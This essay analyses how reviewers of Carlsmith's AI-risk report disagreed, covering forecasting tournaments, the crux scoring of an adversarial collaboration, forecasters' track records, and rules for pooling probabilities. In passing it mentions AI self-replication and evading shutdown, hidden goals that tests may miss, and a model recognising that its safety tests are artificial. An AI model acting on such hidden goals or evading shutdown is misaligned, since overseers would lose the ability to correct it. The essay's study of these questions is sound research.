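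### Do these results carry over to probabilities?

Reviewer reliability is harder to measure for a risk report, because there is usually only one. NeurIPS can compare the differences between papers with the differences between reviewers, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers all assessed the same report. Comparing the report's premises is an imperfect substitute for comparing papers, since the premises concern different subjects and a reviewer's judgment of one may reasonably depend on their judgment of another.

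The scales also differ. Two reviewers who score an application from 1 to 9 can differ by at most a factor of nine. Probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a few very confident reviewers can account for most of the spread on a log scale, as Thorstad did.

A closer comparison comes from a plan to release the sihek, a kingfisher that is extinct in the wild, on a Pacific atoll. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (Ewen, Canessa and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experts' estimates of the risk from seven pathogens, mostly given as probabilities. It measures noise as the difference between two experts' answers divided by the average of the two, so answers of 10% and 30% differ by 100%. The mean difference between pairs ranged from 94% to 151%, depending on the pathogen. If every pair differed by the mean amount, one answer would be about three to seven times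 the other.

On the same measure, the product estimates of Carlsmith's eight reviewers differ by an average of 135%. Their disagreement was therefore ordinary compared with that among wildlife experts judging bird diseases. But the measure can't exceed 200%, so it would barely reflect how much further Thorstad's estimate is from the others.

The kingfisher experts discussed their answers and could revise them, but the noise hardly changed. Ewen and colleagues conclude that the experts had different ideas of how the diseases behave, and that misunderstood wording was probably not the main cause of the noise.

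Turning an opinion into a number also adds noise, in reviews of both grants and risk reports. In Pier's experiment, reviewers who listed similar strengths and weaknesses gave different scores. A member of the team told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was internally consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers of a risk report could write much the same objections and give estimates of 1% and 10%. Comparing their comments as well as their figures would reveal this.

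Wording still matters in some cases. The superforecaster who answered Carlsmith's questions twice did so for two definitions of "strategic awareness". Their evidence and general outlook were the same both times, so the definition explains the gap between the two sets of answers. This is more informative than comparing two people who may have read the term differently. Carlsmith averaged the two sets in his spreadsheet because they had distorted the median. Averaging them was reasonable for a summary, but it hid the effect of the definition.

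Even transcription can add noise. Good Judgment's original data listed another superforecaster's answer to several questions as 0.01%. Carlsmith read the written review and changed those entries, in one case to "less than 0.5%" and in another to "less than 0.5% or 5%". Someone calculating the spread from the original file would have treated a vague upper limit as a very confident estimate.

### Who reviewed Carlsmith's report?

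Open Philanthropy solicited reviews from various sources and published those that the reviewers agreed to make public. It added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

Publishing or withholding one review can change the range far more than the median. The first ten published totals have a median of 2%, and adding Lifland's and Levinstein's raises it to nearly 3%. If the economist gave a total, including it would put the median between 2% and 3.5%, whatever the number was. But an extreme total from the economist could have made the range thousands of times wider, and withholding Thorstad's review would have made it up to about 50 times narrower.

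The range also depends on how many people answer. If estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the highest of 12 answers will typically be about 1,800 times the lowest, and the highest of 21 about 6,000 times. The standard deviation is therefore a fairer way to compare the 12 reviewers with the 21 superforecasters than the ratio of highest to lowest, although outliers affect it too.

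In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed a wider group of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked a random subset how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Group | How it was formed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 12 reviewers | Open Philanthropy solicited reviews | About 3% by 2070, by the six steps |
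| 21 superforecasters, working alone | Good Judgment recruited people with strong forecasting records | 0.3% by 2070, by the six steps |
| AI Impacts survey | Researchers who had published at leading venues received an email, and about 15% answered | 5%, by any route and with no deadline |

The survey shows that moderately high estimates are common among people whom Open Philanthropy didn't choose. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Four of Carlsmith's 12 reviewers gave totals that high. The survey asked about a broader risk, so its higher median doesn't show that AI researchers are more worried than Carlsmith's reviewers.

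The wording of the question also seems to have affected the answers. Another random subset of respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice as high as for the broader question, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The groups were large and random, so chance differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. Mentioning loss of control probably made respondents think of a danger they would otherwise have neglected.

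### When does a panel's spread represent a population?

A commissioner who wants good criticism has a reason to invite people with unusual views. Suppose 80% of a field's experts estimate a risk at 1%, while 10% say 0.1% and another 10% say 10%. On a base-10 log scale, the variance of these estimates is 0.2. If the commissioner invites four people from each group, the variance among the 12 is 0.67, more than three times as large. The panel may produce excellent objections, but its spread overstates the field's disagreement because the commissioner invited equal numbers from each group.

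A commissioner who knows the true size of each camp can correct this by weighting the reviewers. Each person's weight is their camp's share of the field divided by its share of the panel, which here gives 0.8 / 0.333 = 2.4 for the middle camp and 0.1 / 0.333 = 0.3 for each of the other two. The weighted variance is 0.2 again. But Open Philanthropy had no list of everyone competent to judge Carlsmith's argument, let alone their opinions, so nobody can calculate these weights for its reviewers.

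A panel's spread can represent a population only if the commissioner first defines that population, which for a report like Carlsmith's could be AI researchers, forecasters or philosophers. The commissioner must then invite people at random from a list, and most of those invited must reply. They should also give their estimates before seeing one another's or the author's, since seeing either can make the estimates more alike, but Carlsmith's reviewers could see his.

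Few surveys on AI risk meet the condition about replies. If 38% of the AI Impacts respondents give a probability of at least 10%, but only 15% of those invited responded, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Those limits assume that the people who didn't reply all think alike, which is very unlikely, but a smaller bias is quite possible, because researchers who think about AI risk a lot may be more willing to answer questions about it. Field's 2025 survey had an even lower response rate, about 10%.

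Even with perfect sampling, a small panel would give only a rough estimate of the spread. If 12 people are drawn at random from a population whose estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the panel's. If the panel's standard deviation is one log unit, the typical disagreement in the population could be from fivefold to fiftyfold.

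The kingfisher study had the same limitation. Ewen and colleagues chose seven experienced wildlife veterinarians, seeking a mix of men and women from several countries. This is a sensible way to find people who can judge bird diseases, but seven people chosen for variety can't show how much veterinarians in general would disagree.

### Does disagreement predict error?

Even a perfectly representative panel measures disagreement, which isn't the same as uncertainty. Ten people asked about a fair coin will all give heads a 50% chance. They have no disagreement and no idea how the coin will land. For an event with a yes or no outcome, the relation is

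m × (1 − m) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

where p is each person's probability and m is the average. The left side is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who adopts the average. If everyone says 10%, it equals 0.09, and all of it is uncertainty that each person already acknowledges. If half say 0% and half say 20%, the total is still 0.09, but disagreement supplies 0.01 of it. The reviewers' spread can therefore grow or shrink while the uncertainty about the catastrophe stays the same.

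Economists can study this because professional forecasters make predictions every quarter and soon learn the results. In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros examined a survey in which forecasters gave both a single figure for inflation and probabilities for different ranges. The single figures usually differed less from one forecaster to another than the spread of each forecaster's own probabilities would suggest. Someone who looked only at the disagreement would have underestimated how uncertain the forecasters were.

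Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained in 2010 why the gap varies by dividing forecast uncertainty into the forecasters' disagreement and the variability of future shocks that affect everyone's forecast alike. Suppose disagreement and these common shocks each have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The total is then √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 points. If the standard deviation of the common shocks rises to 2 points, the total rises to about 2.1, about three times as large, with no change in disagreement. Lahiri and Sheng found that disagreement is a better guide to uncertainty when the economy is stable, and a transition to AI more capable than people would be very unstable.

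Weather forecasters have a better tool called an ensemble, a set of forecasts made by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. When the runs diverge, the forecast should be less trustworthy. Jeffrey Whitaker and Andrew Loughe showed in 1998 that the spread is most useful for predicting error when it is unusually large or small for the time of year, and that the correlation between spread and error depends on how much the spread varies from day to day.

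Even a perfect ensemble would have a modest correlation. Suppose the error on each day follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals that day's spread, and let β be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the spread across days. The correlation ρ between the spread and the size of the error is then given by

ρ² = (2/π) × (1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π) × e^(−β²))

The correlation ρ between the spread of the forecasts and the absolute error of their average is only 0.25 when β, the standard deviation of the log of the spread, is 0.2. It is about 0.53 when β is 0.5, and it can never exceed 0.80. A wide spread means a large error is more likely, but on many days with a wide spread the average forecast will still be close to the truth by luck.

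Meteorologists can compare thousands of past ensembles with the weather that followed, and adjust the spread if it has been too narrow. Carlsmith's reviews provide only one spread, and there is no outcome yet to compare it with. The runs of an ensemble are also meant to cover the plausible states of the atmosphere, but his reviewers weren't chosen to cover the plausible ways the argument could be wrong.

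## Does debate narrow the gap, and do track records show whom to believe?

If reviewers disagree because each knows something the others don't, discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2025 survey on AI and biological risk, has twice organised discussions of AI risk, and both times most participants kept roughly their original views. It has also begun checking participants' short-term forecasts against events, which might show whose judgement to trust more.

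### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who went through four stages of forecasting and deliberation. The organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

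The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Level noise, the tendency of some people to give higher estimates than others on every question, would produce this pattern, and arguments about AI alone would do little to reduce it.

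Some participants thought little real argument had taken place. One doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, said that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about what a proper debate could achieve.

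In a survey of the public that the Institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. One of the Institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already formed a view. But even a much smaller effect would matter to an author comparing reviews that used different answer formats.

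### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people with opposing views work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

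In the tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The organisers expected each to answer above 10%. Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the gap between them doesn't measure how divided the field is.

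Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. Each call was between one sceptic and one concerned participant, who had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind.

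Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, under which a permanent AI takeover could count even if billions of people survived.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
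|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds. Even that overstates the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public reacted to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, a fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason.

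This result may be fairly typical of such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said their own collaborations had changed their beliefs or their opponents', 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 candidates and about an hour on each of four questions.

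Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one. If AI doesn't do this, she should therefore move to

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

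On average the answer would move her by 5.6 percentage points. To turn this into a score, the study measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The crux's "value of information" is the amount of entropy that Alice expects the answer to remove. In base-ten logarithms,

H(0.20) − 0.35 × H(0.28) − 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.2173 − 0.0901 − 0.1227 = 0.0045

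That is only 2% of her initial 0.2173. The best questions for the concerned group had scores close to this, so even resolving a good crux would leave people with nearly all of their uncertainty.

The study also scores how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. For example, Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, while Yael, a concerned participant, puts it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Their crux is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

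| | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a no would narrow it to 19.2. To weight the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22.2% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then

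0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

So one of the best cruxes in the study would narrow the gap by about one point, or just under 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a 5.35% reduction, to 21.48 points. Their percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to a gap in percentage points, but the difference between the two figures is unimportant.

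The reduction is small because Blake and Yael would change their estimates in the same direction. A yes would raise both estimates, but Yael's by many more percentage points, so the gap would widen. It would narrow only if the answer were no and Yael's estimate fell. Using Yael's probabilities for the two answers, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect evidence to lower her estimate on average, and Blake's estimate hardly changes either way. Using Blake's probabilities, it is 20.9 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely a yes is.

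A very low estimate also limits how much any crux can be expected to change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because otherwise the average of their expected future estimates would exceed their current one. The study also tested each question separately, and several surprising answers together could have a much larger effect.

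Some answers should widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% but would halve that if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would otherwise raise the estimate to about 34%. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would keep her estimate at 0.0000001% either way. By the same weighting, the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

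### What kept the two groups apart?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other, and the researchers found moderate evidence against it. In a survey at the end, members of each group could summarise most of the other side's best arguments.

But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Soares made a similar objection to Carlsmith's premises. An estimate can change a great deal depending on whether it starts from what must go right or what must go wrong. The groups may have understood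 each other's evidence better than they understood this difference.

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. The crux questions tested this, and most of the disagreement would remain whatever the answers turned out to be. The table gives each group's median answers to five of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

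| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
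| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative of these short-term questions was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The five alignment researchers include Soares and Nanda, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report. The participants may have been deferring to their peers, or may have thought that only important new evidence could persuade them. The two groups' lists of top cruxes had only this question in common.

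Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve many novel maths problems by 2030, but it has since done so. By their own answers, this should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

The groups' longer-term expectations differed much more. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises also tended to accept that powerful AI was coming but doubt its supposed consequences.

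Over a thousand years the groups largely agreed. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, to at least one of several bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant annual risk, the chance by 2100 would be

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) = 2.7%

The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, so they must have expected the danger to come mostly later, or mostly in forms that people would survive. But outcomes short of extinction can't explain the whole disagreement about the period before 2100. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

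The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger. One reader of the study objected that this might not be a general difference in how the groups think, because anyone who expects a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. To test this, researchers would need to see how the same people reason about subjects other than AI.

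### Who was right about AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
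| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than the Olympiad result alone, which favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

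The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, but there they were closer to the truth.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat the public but did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

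Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. But the test had little power to distinguish one view of AI risk from another, so this result doesn't show that good forecasters know nothing about the subject. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 short-term indicators, and similar forecasts get similar scores.

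More recent forecasts show a similar pattern on speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

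Todd's forecasts were also mostly too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 surveyed AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

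Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's most worried reviewers, also have a public record. They helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. They graded themselves, but the revenue forecast is easy to check. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

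All of this concerns how fast AI improves and sells, which is only part of a risk argument. Todd also points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. That fits the sceptics' view that society changes slowly, even though the sceptics were wrong about the technology.

### Has Carlsmith's timelines premise come true?

Carlsmith's first premise was that by 2070 it would become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, meaning systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Enough has happened since his reviewers answered that we can now check each part of that definition against AI in late 2026.

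Advanced capability requires beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research. AI now does this in mathematics, where it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. METR thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. There is much less evidence for military strategy and persuasion, but the definition doesn't require a system to excel at everything.

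On agentic planning, AI agents now make and carry out plans for tasks lasting hours. METR measures the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Current models also seem to pass Garfinkel's stricter test of whether a system can perform better by taking more time to think. Todd lists extra thinking time as one of the four main drivers of recent progress. A reader who wants plans that last for months could still say that AI falls short.

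Strategic awareness means understanding what power over people would achieve. Language models can explain in detail why an agent might want money, allies or protection from shutdown. METR expected Claude Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of its safety tests were artificial, which requires some understanding of its own situation. Nobody has shown how much this knowledge guides a model's plans when no one has asked about power, so this is the hardest part of the definition to check.

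Financial feasibility is the easiest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

Read literally, the premise has probably already come true, more than 40 years before 2070. A stricter reading might require one system that surpasses the best people at science, strategy and persuasion over long projects, and no public evidence shows that such a system exists yet. But even on that reading, a probability of 10% to 30% that one will exist by 2070 is now very hard to defend.

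### What can one premise show about the others?

The next table compares the three reviewers who gave the timelines premise 10% to 30% with the four who gave it more than 75%. The last column gives each product estimate with the premise set to 100% and the other answers unchanged.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Product estimate | Product with timelines at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
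| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% |
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Of the four reviewers who were most confident about timelines, one gave the highest total in the set and another gave the second lowest. An author who trusted all four more because they were right about timelines would still not know whether the risk was tiny or overwhelming.

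Wallace and Anonymous 1 previously had almost the same total, but Wallace's is now about seven times higher. If he still holds his other answers, he should be among the more worried reviewers.

Settling the timelines premise reduces the disagreement. Among the eight reviewers with complete answers and no extreme outliers, the variance of the log product falls by 34% when everyone's answer on timelines is set to 100%. The highest product is then 42 times the lowest, down from 107 times. The 34% reduction exceeds timelines' 20% share of the divergence because these reviewers' answers on timelines tended to rise and fall with their other answers.

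That tendency is only weak evidence that someone who was right about timelines is more likely to be right about the rest. Across the eight reviewers, the correlation between the logarithm of the timelines answer and the logarithm of the product of the other answers is 0.61, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The correlation disappears if Thorstad is added. Timelines also contributed almost nothing to the spread among the superforecasters who assessed the same premises.

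Suppose an author had trusted Kokotajlo and Garfinkel equally. They gave probabilities of 77% and 30%, so the outcome favours Kokotajlo by 2.6 to 1, and the author's trust should now be split about 72% to 28%, at least on timelines. With timelines settled, multiplying each reviewer's probabilities for the other premises gives 57% and 1.4%, which average 29% with equal trust. The average would rise to 41% if the shift in trust carried over fully to those premises, and would stay at 29% if it didn't carry over at all. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no link to views on long-term risk, so the author has little reason to go far above 29%.

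The reviewers' reasons are more useful here than their scores. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the later premises partly because he expected APS systems to arrive late. If they arrive in the 2020s, he loses that reason, and his estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment should rise. Wallace suspected that nobody would know how to build APS systems without understanding what motivates them. Developers have built systems that meet or nearly meet the definition, but in March 2026 METR still doubted that Anthropic's tests could reliably detect hidden goals. Wallace's 30% estimate for alignment difficulty therefore looks too low.

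Garfinkel's argument about alignment hardly depends on dates. He expected dangerous behaviour to show up during training and people to stop rewarding it, which could be as true of a system built in 2026 as of one built in 2060. Being wrong about timelines gives him little reason to change that expectation. To test it, researchers would have to observe how systems trained this way behave when they have a real opportunity to gain power.

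## How should an author update on reviewers who disagree?

An author who wants one number from several reviews needs a pooling rule. Three common rules produce results from 1.3% to 17% for the twelve totals in Carlsmith's reviews.

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by twelve, and the median is the middle value. The geometric mean of odds turns each probability p into odds of p/(1−p), averages their logarithms, and converts the result back into a probability. The table counts Soares's "over 77%" as 77% and Anonymous 2's "under 0.001%" as 0.001%.

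| Pooling rule | All twelve reviewers | Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17% | 20% |
| Median | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 7.4% |

Carlsmith's original 5% is higher than two of the three averages for all twelve reviewers, but lower than all three if two reviewers are excluded. Whether the reviews should make him more or less worried therefore depends largely on those two, and one of them, Anonymous 2, probably misread a question. If Anonymous 2 had meant 0.5%, the geometric mean of odds for all twelve would be 2.1% instead of 1.3%, while the mean and median would hardly change.

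### The case for each rule

Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021). One advantage is that it responds to very low estimates. If one reviewer says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it barely changes if the second reviewer's estimate drops to 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. An author should want that drop if the second reviewer has good grounds for the lower estimate.

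Averaging log-odds also gives the same result whether the author adds new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose these two reviewers (at 10% and 0.1%) agree that a new study multiplies the odds by ten. That adds one unit to each reviewer's base-10 log-odds, and so to the average, and the pooled estimate becomes 9.5% in either order. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 27% if the author updates each reviewer's estimate before pooling and 35% if the author updates afterward.

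This objection to the mean is weaker than it looks. Taking the mean in effect treats each reviewer as equally likely to be right. The study should change that weighting, because the reviewer who said 10% had more reason to expect such a result. If the author shifts trust toward that reviewer, from 50:50 to about 65:35, both orders of averaging and updating give 35%.

Sevilla also defends the rule by its record on questions with known answers. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that the rule beat the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. But a mean that gave more weight to recent forecasts scored 0.122, so weighting mattered more than using the rule. Reviewers could be weighted by their answers to test questions like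 those climate researchers have used, but Carlsmith's reviewers didn't answer any.

Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, often prefers the mean because people use the pooled number to make decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with a probability that two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The second option is worth about 25 using the mean, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert said 0.0000001% instead, the geometric mean would rank the option below the certain 10 even if the prize were a thousand times larger, although the other expert still gave it a 10% chance. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, and one superforecaster gave Carlsmith's argument 0%.

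Ord adds that scientists often report the probability their model gives without allowing for mistakes in the model, as Fouchier seems to have done. A tiny probability should get full weight in the pooled estimate only if the person who gave it has allowed for being wrong.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If exactly one expert is right and the listener can't tell which, the correct answer is the mean, 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Sevilla accepts the mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but keeps the geometric mean of odds for people who have already considered everything, including one another's arguments. Carlsmith's reviewers fall between these cases. Garfinkel and Soares can't both be right about how dangerous training is, but each has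 presumably allowed for the possibility that the other is right.

One misreading or one eccentric reviewer can't move the median far, but the median also doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from it. The twelve reviewers' median would be the same if Soares had said 10%, or if Thorstad had said 1%.

Choosing between the other two rules means choosing which extreme reviewers to trust. Soares and Kokotajlo supply about 70% of the mean, while Thorstad and Anonymous 2 supply about half of the summed log-odds behind the geometric mean. An author who publishes only one of the two means hides that choice, so it is better to publish both and explain what the extreme reviewers believe.

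Ord also gives an example in which every rule of this kind fails. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three people, A, B and C, who each see only their own card. You ask A and B for the probability that C has the highest card, and both say 50%. You can infer from their answers that neither has the king. So C must have it, and the right probability is 100%, but any average of the two answers is 50%. You have to know what each person had seen to use their answers properly.

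### Drawing each premise from a different person

A health economist who writes as Froolow proposed another way to combine people's answers in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a Future Fund contest. The fund had estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if someone builds AGI, and had said that an estimate of 3% would be low enough to change its plans considerably. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using premises adapted from Carlsmith's, and arrived at 1.6%.

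The 1.6% estimate was well below what the respondents as a group had suggested. Multiplying their average answers on each premise gave 18.7%, and when Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. The 1.6% came from a simulation with 5,000 runs. Each run picked a random respondent's answer separately for each premise and multiplied those answers together. Froolow then calculated the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products.

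About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product small and no high answer can compensate. Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, who used it to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no sign of alien civilisations.

Readers objected to the final averaging. One reader imagined tossing a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and another that does so 1% of the time. The chosen coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. Froolow replied that the essay had averaged odds, which does give 50%.

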